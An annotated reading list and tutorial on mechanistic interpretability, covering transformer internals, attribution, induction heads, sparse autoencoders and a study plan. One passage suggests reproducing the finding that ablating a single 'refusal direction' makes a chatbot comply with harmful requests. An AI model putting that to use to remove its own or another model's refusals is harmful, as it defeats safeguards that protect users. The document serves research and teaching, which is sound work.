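# The most influential mechanistic interpretability papers: an annotated reading list

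## What to know before the first paper

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its weights and activations. Weights are numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. Activations are numbers the network computes from its weights and the current input, so they change with every input. Engineers write the training procedure but not the weights, and the finished network comes without source code or comments. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the job to working backwards from a compiled program to code a person can read.

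Most of the later papers are about the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A reader who understands, step by step, how a transformer processes a sentence has most of the background needed to read the papers.

### One prompt through a transformer

A model that predicts the next word might be given the prompt "The capital of France is". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from the model's fixed vocabulary. This prompt probably becomes five tokens, one per word. Each token has its own row of numbers, or vector, in a table called the embedding matrix. The model now has five vectors, one at each position in the prompt.

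Each of these vectors is the start of a residual stream, the running vector at a position that every layer reads from and adds to. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Layers only add to it, so a later layer can remove something an earlier layer wrote only by adding the negative.

A layer has two parts. The first, attention, contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from earlier positions to the current one. In the example, a head could copy some of what the stream holds at "France" into the stream at "is". Where a head reads from and what it copies are separate calculations, and the papers on reading weights analyze each one.

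The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer comes next and processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a larger set of numbers, called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has entries. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the size of the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a rough division of labour in which heads route and combine information across positions, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts. For example, a head might bring "France" to the last position, where an MLP layer might turn "capital" and "France" into "Paris". Real models are messier than this and have many layers (GPT-3 has 96).

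After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

Elhage and colleagues suggest considering a transformer with no layers. The embedding would go straight to the unembedding, and since nothing could move between positions, the model could only learn which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). Every full-sized transformer still contains this direct path, and the layers add to it.

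Newer models such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use different versions of both attention and the MLP layer, but the outline above is still the one to learn first.

### Adding up the contributions

Because layers only ever add, the final vector is a sum, and so is every logit. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the logit of a token *w* in this form:

logit(*w*) = *x* · *U*(*w*) + Σ *a* · *U*(*w*) + Σ *m* · *U*(*w*)

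Here *x* is the embedding at the final position, *a* and *m* are what a layer's attention and MLP parts add at that position, and the sums run over all layers. *U*(*w*) is the unembedding column for the token. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

As a small example, suppose the residual stream has three entries and the model has one attention head and one MLP layer. Let the unembedding column for "Paris" be (0, 1, 1) and the one for "London" be (1, 1, 0).

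| Source | Vector it adds at "is" | Points for "Paris" | Points for "London" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "is" | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention head | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| MLP layer | (0, 1, 3) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Final stream (sum) | (1, 3, 4) | 7 | 4 | 3 |

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls this method direct logit attribution. The last column is the most important. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit can't be interpreted on its own, and papers often report the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens instead. If "Paris" and "London" were the only candidates, a difference of 3 in favor of "Paris" would give it a probability of about 95%.

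On these numbers, the MLP layer accounts for the entire preference and the head for none of it. But the MLP layer's output depended on the head. The MLP layer read the stream after the head had written to it, and without the head nothing at the final position would mark the country as France, so the MLP layer would have added a different vector. Direct attribution counts what a component adds to the output itself and misses its effect through later components, which is one reason so many of the papers remove or swap parts of a model and run it again.

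The sum can also mislead when later components erase what an earlier one wrote, as *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents in a four-layer transformer. If a further layer in the toy model writes (0, −2, 0), the head still gets its 2 points for "Paris", though none of its vector survives to the end. The arithmetic also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer of a real transformer reads it. Barez and colleagues, following Elhage and colleagues, fold most of that step into the neighbouring weights and treat what remains as a single scaling factor. That factor depends on the input, so the approximation holds for only one input at a time.

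### Six words

A *neuron* is one of the numbers in the middle of an MLP layer. A neuron would be easy to interpret if it were large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars.

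A *direction* is a fixed set of proportions across many activations or, geometrically, an arrow in the space they span. In the toy model, (0, 1, 1) is the direction that raises the score for "Paris", and the dot product measures how far the stream points along it.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, usually taken to be a direction. For example, a model may extract features such as "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" from the token "dog" (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*). Definitions differ, so two papers that count the features in a model may be counting different things. Bereska and Gavves define a feature as a unit that cannot be split into simpler independent factors, whether or not humans have a name for it. Barez and colleagues require a structure that both predicts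 a concept and changes the model's behaviour when someone manipulates it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call any subspace of the representation a feature and use experiments to determine whether it means anything.

A *circuit* is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. Rai and colleagues give the example of the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D". If a model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", it should predict "urs" next. One attention head stores, at the earlier "urs", the information that the previous token was "D". A second head uses that information at the final "D" to raise the logit of "urs".

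A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. For example, a probe might use a middle layer's activations to predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request. An *ablation* removes a component's contribution to see what changes, by setting it to zero, its average, or its value on another input. Setting the MLP layer's contribution to zero in the toy model leaves "Paris" and "London" tied at 3 points each.

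The difference between probing and intervention matters more than any other vocabulary here. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers regularly describe their evidence as stronger than it is, and they use refusal as an example. A probe that accurately predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows that refusal can be decoded there. It doesn't show that the model uses that information, since earlier layers might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then they do affect refusal on the prompts tested. But this intervention still doesn't show that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or one that will hold up against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals).

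### What makes it mechanistic

Most tests of AI systems don't examine the model's internals. A test might ask a model for the capitals of two hundred countries and count the right answers. Input attribution, a related family of methods, estimates which parts of the input mattered. If the question were about the capital of France, it would presumably highlight "France". Neither approach explains how the model gets from "France" to "Paris". As Barez and colleagues stress, two models can give identical answers on a test while one uses a robust method and the other uses a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is supposed to distinguish between them.

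Researchers disagree about where the field's boundaries lie. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly around 2020 in a series of articles on image classifiers. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a classification. The distinction was clear in computer vision, but when the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, other people had already been studying internal representations there for years, using probes, attention maps and single-neuron experiments. Those people had also had their own popular workshop since 2018.

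Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current meanings of "mechanistic interpretability." The narrowest covers only work that identifies causal mechanisms inside the network, and a broader one covers any description of a model's internals. The other two are social. One covers work by the community that grew up around the circuits articles, much of it motivated by AI safety, and the other covers all interpretability research. The survey by Barez and colleagues requires that a paper both examine the internals and intervene on them, which excludes a paper that only trains a probe. The survey by Rai and colleagues accepts any work that describes the internals, so it would include that paper. Some researchers would set a stricter standard, a complete causal path from input to output, which the two-head circuit in the "Dursley" example would not meet.

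Researchers are still trying to define mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes defining it by the explanations the field produces, which must, among other things, be causal and falsifiable. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the community still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". The label therefore guarantees very little about a paper's evidence, so it is better to check whether the researchers changed something inside the model and what happened when they did.

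### Which parts are the right units?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. If the test fails, either the hypothesis or the split was wrong. The first step is harder than it looks, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) says that an analysis is doomed if it makes wrong assumptions about the network's basic units.

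Neurons and attention heads are the obvious parts of a network to study because the architecture supplies them, but they don't always have a single function. Early work on image models examined individual neurons, which are distinct objects in the computation because the nonlinear function in an MLP layer acts on each one separately. Researchers then found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and later found that a single attention head can also do several unrelated jobs.

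The residual stream has no natural axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotate the whole space, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the outputs stay exactly the same. So in the toy model, it isn't useful to ask what the second of the three numbers means by itself.

Much of the literature studies directions in a network's activation space, but there are endlessly many directions, and researchers need a way to pick out the ones that matter. If networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting directions overlap slightly (the idea called superposition), nobody will find those features by inspecting axes. One response is to train sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of candidate features from the activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes other researchers who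 study the geometry of activity across many units at once. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* argues for another unit of analysis, in which a vector for an item is multiplied by a vector for its role in a structure. Researchers can also start from a human concept and search the network for whatever corresponds to it. They then don't have to split the network up first, but they find only what someone thought to look for.

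So the question is open, and the papers are easier to follow as a series of bets on the answer.

### What to learn first

The prerequisites are modest. Nanda and Smith's guide to the skills the field needs puts linear algebra first. Readers should know what a basis is, how to change it, and why a matrix is a map from one space to another. Someone who can do the dot products in the table above and see why rotating the stream changes nothing has the main idea. The guide also lists gradients and the chain rule from calculus, which training uses to compute the adjustment to each weight. The other requirements are basic probability, Python, and enough PyTorch (the standard library for building neural networks) to fit a straight line to data.

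They then recommend writing and training a tiny version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They admit this is hard, but they think anyone who manages it basically understands the architecture. People can do much of machine learning while treating the model as a black box, but not mechanistic interpretability, because a claim about a head or an MLP layer is a claim about a particular matrix in a particular place. Writing the code also exposes gaps that reading can hide. A reader can accept that "each head adds its output to the residual stream" without knowing the dimensions of anything, but the program won't run until the matrices fit.

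Those who would rather start by reading can follow the Bau Lab's interpretability course. It covers the overall structure of the transformer before any particular method, and assigns the 2024 primer for notation, then the framework by Elhage and colleagues.

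## Which papers to read first, and how closely

A paper belongs on a short reading list if later papers build on it, if it changed what researchers do, or if its failure taught them something lasting. The framework by Elhage and colleagues belongs because most later work on language models uses its account of attention heads. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, usually called ROME after its editing method, helped make activation patching (copying an activation from one run of a model into another) a standard technique. It also belongs because follow-up work showed that its editing results supported weaker conclusions than they first seemed to.

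The case for reading *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* is less clear, because it studies a tiny network that does modular addition, and little in the field builds on it directly. It's still worth reading because it explains that network almost completely, and nobody has managed anything similar for a large model.

Most papers need only a skim. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Nanda (2025) recommends putting a lot of effort into a few papers and very little into most, and reading at least one carefully from beginning to end. A sensible routine is to read the abstract, look at the main figures, and find out what later papers said about the result before deciding whether to continue. For a paper worth reading closely, it helps to write one sentence stating its main claim and another stating what the researchers changed inside the model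 to support it. If you can't write the second sentence, it's worth rereading the experiments before starting another paper.

### How the papers depend on each other

| Paper | Year | What it needs | What it led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In* | 2020 | Nothing | The search for circuits in language models |
| *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | 2021 | How a transformer works | Most circuit analysis of language models |
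| *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* | 2022 | *Mathematical Framework* | Studies of how circuits form during training |
| *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (ROME) | 2022 | The residual stream | Wider use of activation patching; papers disputing what its edits show |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | 2022 | Features as directions | Sparse autoencoders for language models |
| *Interpretability in the Wild* (the IOI paper) | 2022 | *Mathematical Framework*; ablation | Automated circuit discovery; a test case for later methods |
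| *Emergent World Representations* (Othello-GPT) | 2022 | Probes | A follow-up that found a simpler representation |
| *Progress Measures for Grokking* | 2023 | *Mathematical Framework* | Little directly |
| *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* | 2023 | The IOI paper | Faster, gradient-based versions |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | 2023 | *Toy Models* | Sparse autoencoders on large models |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | 2024 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | Steering with features; comparisons with simpler methods |
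| *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* | 2024 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | Attribution graphs |
| *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* | 2024 | Directions; ablation | Replications on other models |
| *Circuit Tracing* | 2025 | Transcoders | Public tools for making attribution graphs |

The shortest route to recent work is to read *A Mathematical Framework*, *Toy Models*, *Towards Monosemanticity*, the transcoder paper and *Circuit Tracing*, in that order. The IOI paper isn't needed to follow these, but it gives the reader a lot of practice with ablation and patching, which researchers use to check whether an attribution graph is right. It finds the components GPT-2 uses to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary".

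### How reading lists age

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has published two lists of his favourite papers with advice on what to read and skip. *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* (Nanda, 2022) sorts papers into four levels of priority. Version 2 (Nanda, 2024) groups most papers by topic and puts the less essential ones in a "Bonus" section. His 2025 guide is mostly about learning to do research, but in it he also says which kinds of work he no longer recommends.

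| Work | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction-heads paper | Second priority | Bonus | No separate verdict |
| Grokking | Third priority | Bonus | Toy models of this kind are a past fad |
| Circuits made of attention heads, as in the IOI paper | Third priority | Worth knowing, but out of fashion | A past fad, though patching is still useful |
| Sparse autoencoders | Absent; a later edit adds *Towards Monosemanticity* at top priority | Eight papers; among the most promising tools | Small improvements to the method are a fad near its end |
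| Attribution graphs | Absent | Absent | Recommended |

The biggest change concerns sparse autoencoders. In 2024 Nanda thought they were among the field's best hopes, although he expected researchers' understanding of them to change substantially within a year or two. By September 2025 he had concluded that they weren't the game-changer he had hoped for, but he still recommended them as a tool, especially when researchers don't know what they're looking for. Someone who found only the 2024 list might now spend months on a small improvement to the method.

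Nanda moved the induction-heads and grokking papers to "Bonus" because, in his opinion, nothing important in the field had properly built on them. He still called the grokking paper, which is his own, one of the most rigorous pieces of reverse engineering. He also thinks everyone should understand induction heads, but the framework paper had already introduced them. Others would rank the induction-heads paper higher. Barez and colleagues use induction heads as a case study in three chapters of their survey, on features, circuits and training. Sawant and Krejčí's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes later experiments that froze chosen activations during training to find out why these heads appear so suddenly. Those experiments seem to build on the paper, whether or not they count as important.

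A ranking also depends on who made it and why. In his 2024 list, Nanda openly favours recent work and work from his own circle, and he labels nine entries as products of a mentoring program he runs. About a year and a half later, he wrote that the list badly needed an update, and that even a year of use had justified the effort of making it.

The advice on foundations has lasted much better. Both lists put the framework and *Toy Models* near the top, with almost identical instructions about which sections to read. That's a good reason to start with those two papers and to trust any list less about which tool to work on next. The guide is a year old, so the models and software it recommends are worth checking before use.

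### A weekend

About 12 hours is enough to understand one circuit properly.

The first paper to read is *Zoom In*, which is short and mostly conceptual and takes about an hour. It claims that networks contain understandable features and that these connect into understandable circuits, and much of the later work tests these claims. The next is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which takes about four hours. The parts worth concentrating on are its overview, its section on induction heads, and its account of skip-trigrams, which are patterns where an earlier token and the current one together make some next token more likely. In both of his reading lists, Nanda advises skipping the eigenvalues and tensor products, which take the most effort for the least insight.

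A reader can start with the introduction and first two sections of *Toy Models*, which take two hours and explain why individual neurons are often the wrong thing to study. The material on geometry can be left for later, since it may not apply to real models. The figures in *Circuit Tracing* take another hour and show how the field developed next.

Use the last four hours to find an induction head, like the second head in the "Dursley" example, in GPT-2 Small. The software library TransformerLens can record every head's attention pattern, and the test takes only a few lines of code:

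1. Generate *n* = 50 random tokens and repeat the sequence once, to make 100 tokens numbered from 0 to 99. Because the tokens are random, ordinary knowledge of English is no help in predicting the second half.
2. Run the model. For each of its 144 heads, compute the average attention from each token in the second half to the token that followed its earlier copy. If *A*(*i*, *j*) is the attention from position *i* to position *j*, then

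   score = (1/*n*) Σ *A*(*i*, *i* − *n* + 1), summed over *i* from *n* to 2*n* − 1.

3. Rank the heads. A few should score far above the rest.
4. Ablate the top few together and see whether the model gets worse at predicting the second half. Then ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison. Removing only one head may show little, because later components can compensate for the loss.

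A reader who understands the framework should also be able to explain why a one-layer model can't easily contain this circuit. The second head uses the first head's output, so the two can't work in parallel.

### A month

Nanda's guide recommends spending at most a month on the basics before starting research. A reader who puts in 20 hours a week, about half of them on code, can get through the main methods in that time.

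In the first week, follow the weekend plan and use the remaining eight hours to write a small GPT-2 from scratch.

The second week covers how to find where a behaviour happens in a model. *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching*, a practical note by Heimersheim and Nanda, is best read before the IOI paper because it explains the method's pitfalls. ROME's experiments on locating facts are worth reading closely, though a skim of its editing method is enough. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* is best read right afterwards, since it found no correlation between the layers where patching mattered and the layers that were easiest to edit.

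The exercise uses a small open model that can complete both "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Babe Ruth plays the sport of". You can copy the residual stream at "Jordan" into the same layer at "Ruth", one layer at a time, and plot the logit for "basketball" minus the logit for "baseball". Both prompts ask about sport, so the copy mainly changes which athlete the model processes. Before running it, you can try to predict the shape of the graph. The copy should shift the answer toward "basketball" in early layers and stop doing so once attention heads have moved the athlete's information to the end of the prompt.

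The third week is for sparse autoencoders. *Towards Monosemanticity* deserves a full reading because it explains both the method and the reasons for it. The case studies are the best part of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The reader can then choose a feature from a public sparse autoencoder, read the passages that activate it most strongly, and write a one-line description. The next step is to use that description to predict which of 20 new passages from a different dataset will activate the feature. The change of dataset matters because *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* found that a single neuron appeared to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a completely different one on another.

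A good plan for the fourth week is to read the transcoder paper and *Circuit Tracing*, then make an attribution graph on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features. Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, is a good model to use. The reader can then use the graph to write down one prediction about what will happen if a particular word in the prompt changes, and test it. An explanation that would fit any result is too vague.

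### The start of a research project

At this point the reading order reverses. The reader chooses a question, reads the most relevant recent paper in full, and goes back to older papers only when something in it doesn't make sense. A first project might take 40 hours, with eight for that paper, four for critiques of it and the closest competing papers, and 28 for reproducing one result and extending it.

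*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* is a good paper to start with. It finds a single direction in a chatbot's activations that controls whether the chatbot refuses harmful requests. Repeating the experiment on a newer model is fairly easy because the prompts already exist, but applying the method to a different concept is harder because it needs new data. The guide advises beginners against *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which is highly technical, and against training cross-layer transcoders (transcoders whose features can write to several later layers), which takes a lot of computing power.

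The exercise is to include a control that could undermine the result. If removing the refusal direction makes the model comply, the control is to check whether removing a random direction does too. Nanda gives the example of a method for making models forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors thought it worked because it used a meaningful direction, but follow-up work found that a random vector worked just as well.

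### When to read a survey

A survey is better than a paper for looking up a method, comparing its variants or finding out what has happened since a famous result. It's worse for learning how to judge evidence, because it usually reduces months of experiments to a sentence.

Barez and colleagues wrote the most current broad survey, which covers work up to mid-2026 and includes code notebooks that reproduce key findings. They ask whether each method helps with safety in practice, because they say this has been assumed but largely untested. Bereska and Gavves also focus on safety, but their survey dates from 2024 and is now more useful for learning concepts than for learning the state of the field.

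Rai and colleagues' review is the best choice for a beginner who has a question but no method for answering it. It organizes the field by research task and gives a workflow for each, so someone who wants to know whether a model represents a particular property gets different steps from someone who wants to see what features it has. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is for people who want to change a model's behaviour. It tags more than 200 papers by how they locate the relevant components and how they intervene on them.

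*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, is the paper to read for research ideas. Nanda recommends it but warns readers not to defer to it too much, because opinionated researchers wrote their own sections.

A survey may include unsound results. Sawant and Krejčí, for instance, set out to map the available tools and did not formally assess the quality of the studies they included.

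### Common mistakes

It's easy to read only one lab's work without noticing. All three papers in the top tier of Nanda's 2022 list came from Chris Olah and his collaborators. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's website for its interpretability research, has the framework, the induction-heads paper, *Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, but it isn't a complete history. The IOI paper came from Redwood Research, and ROME came from researchers including Kevin Meng and David Bau.

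Older work gets forgotten in the same way. Rai and colleagues report complaints that papers in the field reinvent existing techniques and overlook important baselines. Barez and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders build directly on 1990s research into sparse coding.

Skipping the follow-up is probably the worse mistake. The original Othello paper trained a model on moves in the board game and found that linear probes could not recover the board, which seemed to be strong evidence against the idea that models represent features as directions. Nanda then found that linear probes did work when they were trained to classify pieces as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. Someone who read only the first paper would draw nearly the opposite conclusion.

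People also mistake evidence that a method works for evidence that it works better than the alternatives. To make Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic researchers amplified one sparse autoencoder feature, and the chatbot kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the feature affected behaviour, but not that amplifying it worked better than a simpler steering vector or a prompt. Even so, it convinced many people that steering a model requires a sparse autoencoder.

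Some people read for too long. When a recent graduate asked how long to spend choosing a research area before learning the basics, Nanda replied that a weekend on a small project would probably teach them more about whether the field suited them than a lot of reading would.

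## Reading the weights: vision circuits, attention heads and induction

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues that the individual parts of a neural network are meaningful. Many researchers doubted this at the time. Some thought that image classifiers recognised little besides texture, and that people who reported neurons for faces or ears had misread them. The paper draws on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, and its examples come from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The later papers on language models kept its method of taking a small piece of a network, reading the weights that connect its parts, and working out an algorithm from them.

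### Curves, dogs and cars

*Zoom In* makes three claims, which it calls speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which correspond to directions in activation space and which people can understand. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, known as universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

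The best evidence for features and circuits comes from a family of curve-detecting neurons in an early layer. Each one responds to a curved line or edge with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular angle, and together they cover the full circle. Images generated to maximise a neuron's activation show curves, as do the photographs that activate it most. When those photographs are rotated, the neuron's activation gradually falls and the neuron for the next angle becomes active. Each neuron also responds to artificial curves at the right angle, but only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners.

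They then examined the weights. InceptionV1 applies each neuron at every location in the image, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights (5 by 5 in this case), one for each relative location. In the grid between an earlier, cruder curve detector and a later one at the same angle, the positive weights formed a curve. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at each point along an arc. Earlier detectors for the opposite angle had negative weights along the same arc, so they suppress the later neuron.

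Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following this description, and the result behaved much like the original. This is their strongest test, because it shows that the algorithm they described is enough to detect curves. It doesn't rule out that the original neurons also respond to some rare second kind of image, and many of the smaller weights remained unexplained.

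A circuit that detects dogs' heads spans four layers. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and right. These pathways suppress each other, then feed into neurons that respond to both directions. The researchers had not yet tested this account by editing the weights, so it deserves less confidence than the one about curves.

The car circuit is less tidy. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars, with positive weights from wheel detectors at the bottom of its window and from window detectors at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since a later layer can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. It makes weights much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings,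 one weight stands for 25 possible connections. (The essay's other example, a neuron for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, has since had a reinterpretation.)

Universality has the weakest support. The researchers had seen curve detectors and one other low-level feature in four kinds of vision network, and they called this evidence anecdotal. They thought research on circuits could continue without universality, but that it would then have to take a handful of important models one by one.

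The essay's seven arguments about curve detectors deserve the most attention, because readers can use them as a checklist for judging any later claim that a neuron or direction "represents" something. Readers can leave the closing pages on Thomas Kuhn and the history of the microscope for later.

### Splitting an attention head in two

Elhage and colleagues tried to do the same for language models but made little progress with neurons, which they found hard to form hypotheses about. They therefore removed the MLP layers and studied small attention-only transformers, which made the mathematics simple enough to do by hand. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they call leaving them out a major weakness.

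An attention head has four weight matrices, called query (*Q*), key (*K*), value (*V*) and output (*O*). Write *x*(*j*) for the residual stream at position *j*, and *A*(*i*, *j*) for the share of its attention that the head at position *i* gives to position *j*. The head multiplies each *x*(*j*) by *V* to get a shorter vector, often with 64 or 128 entries. It averages these vectors using the attention shares as weights, and multiplies the result by *O* to return it to the size of the stream. Because all these steps are linear, *O* can move inside the sum:

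output(*i*) = *O* · Σ *A*(*i*, *j*) *V* *x*(*j*) = Σ *A*(*i*, *j*) (*OV*) *x*(*j*), summed over *j* ≤ *i*

The attention shares come from scores. The head multiplies the stream at *i* by *Q* and the stream at *j* by *K*, then takes the dot product:

score(*i*, *j*) = (*Q* *x*(*i*)) · (*K* *x*(*j*)) = *x*(*i*)ᵀ (*Q*ᵀ*K*) *x*(*j*)

The softmax function turns the scores for all positions up to *i* into shares that add up to 1. (Real transformers also divide the scores by a constant.)

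*V* and *O* appear only as the product *OV*, and *Q* and *K* only as *Q*ᵀ*K*. So the head has two parts that can be studied separately. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there. If two later positions attend equally strongly to the same earlier token, the head adds the same vector from that token at both.

Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment to show that the separation is legitimate. One runs the model once, recording every attention pattern, then runs it again with those patterns frozen. In an attention-only model, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Attribution graphs later used the same method, which leaves the attention patterns unexplained.

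### A one-layer model as a sum of paths

Let *t*(*j*) be a list with one entry per vocabulary token, which is 1 for the token at position *j* and 0 for all the others. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix *E* gives that token's embedding. In a model with a single attention layer, the final stream at position *i* is the embedding plus what each head added. Multiplying this by the unembedding matrix *U* gives the logits:

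logits(*i*) = *UE* *t*(*i*) + Σₕ Σⱼ *A*ₕ(*i*, *j*) · *UO*ₕ*V*ₕ*E* *t*(*j*)

This is the path expansion. The term *UE* *t*(*i*) is the direct path from embedding to unembedding. Every other term is a path from one token, through one head *h*, to the logits. The scores expand the same way, to *t*(*i*)ᵀ *E*ᵀ*Q*ₕᵀ*K*ₕ*E* *t*(*j*).

Each head now reduces to two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One contains the attention score for each pair of current and earlier tokens, and the other contains the effect of each earlier token on each possible next token. Anyone can look up large entries without running the model, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

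A large entry in both tables gives a skip-trigram. For example, if "Israel" appeared earlier, "nes" becomes more likely after "K", because the text may be about the Knesset. Most heads seem to use their capacity for copying. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly raise the probability of the token they attend to.

The two-table structure also creates predictable errors. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" in "keep … in mind" and of "bay" in "keep … at bay". The QK table must give high scores for attending to "keep" from both "in" and "at". The OV table must make both "mind" and "bay" more likely whenever the head attends to "keep", whether the current word is "in" or "at". So the head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in real heads. Other heads or the direct path might compensate, and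 nobody had measured how much these errors reduced the model's accuracy.

A one-layer model is more than a list of skip-trigrams, because softmax makes tokens compete for attention. Suppose the head gives "keep" a high score but gives another word a much higher one, and copies nothing useful from that other word. Whenever the other word appears earlier in the text, the head nearly stops attending to "keep" and the pattern disappears. This interaction involves four tokens, so a table of three-token patterns can't capture it. The tables are exact, but an entry doesn't determine how much a token will matter in a particular text.

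Elhage and colleagues say this gives only a limited understanding. They compare it to understanding a giant linear regression, where no step is mysterious but there is far too much for anyone to hold in their head.

### How heads combine

In a two-layer model, the first layer's output can affect a second-layer head through the head's query, key or value matrix. Q-composition changes the query, K-composition changes the keys, and V-composition changes what the head copies.

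Q- and K-composition let the second head attend to positions it could not otherwise select. V-composition only chains two copying steps. If one head copies from the previous word and another from the subject of the sentence, the pair copies from the word before the subject. The paper calls such a pair a virtual attention head. Ablating all these chains in a small two-layer model had little effect, so a first-time reader can skip the pages about them. K-composition matters much more because it produces induction heads.

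### An induction head, step by step

An induction head, like the second head in the "Dursley" example, continues a pattern that has appeared before. Given the tokens A B C D A, it helps the model predict B, the token that followed the first A.

In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before it. Its OV circuit copies that earlier token's identity into a separate part of the residual stream. In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 computes its query from the current token, A. It computes its keys from the copied identities, so each position's key represents the token before it.

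| Position | Token | Identity copied in by the previous-token head | Matches the current token, A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None | No |
| 2 | B | A | Yes |
| 3 | C | B | No |
| 4 | D | C | No |
| 5 | A | D | No |

Position 2 gets by far the highest score and therefore most of the attention. The induction head's OV circuit then copies the token at that position, B, which raises B's logit. If no position matches, the head attends to the start of the text and does almost nothing.

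The important part of the score, with subscripts for the two layers, is

score(*i*, *j*) ≈ *t*(*i*)ᵀ *M* *t*(*j* − 1), where *M* = *E*ᵀ*Q*₂ᵀ*K*₂*O*₁*V*₁*E*

*M* has large entries where the two tokens are the same. Because of the −1, the head attends to a position when the token *before* it matches the current one. Elhage and colleagues checked the weights of the heads they had identified and found that *M* tended to match tokens with themselves and that the OV circuits copied, as the account requires.

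A single layer can't do this. The right prediction is B after A B C D A and D after A D C B A. In a one-layer model without position information, the final A attends over the same collection of tokens in both texts. The path expansion then adds up identical terms, so the model must make the same prediction for both. With position information, a head that always attended three places back would get both texts right, but it would fail as soon as the gap between the two As changed. To handle any gap, the score has to depend on the token at *j* − 1, but in the first layer the stream at *j* doesn't contain that token yet.

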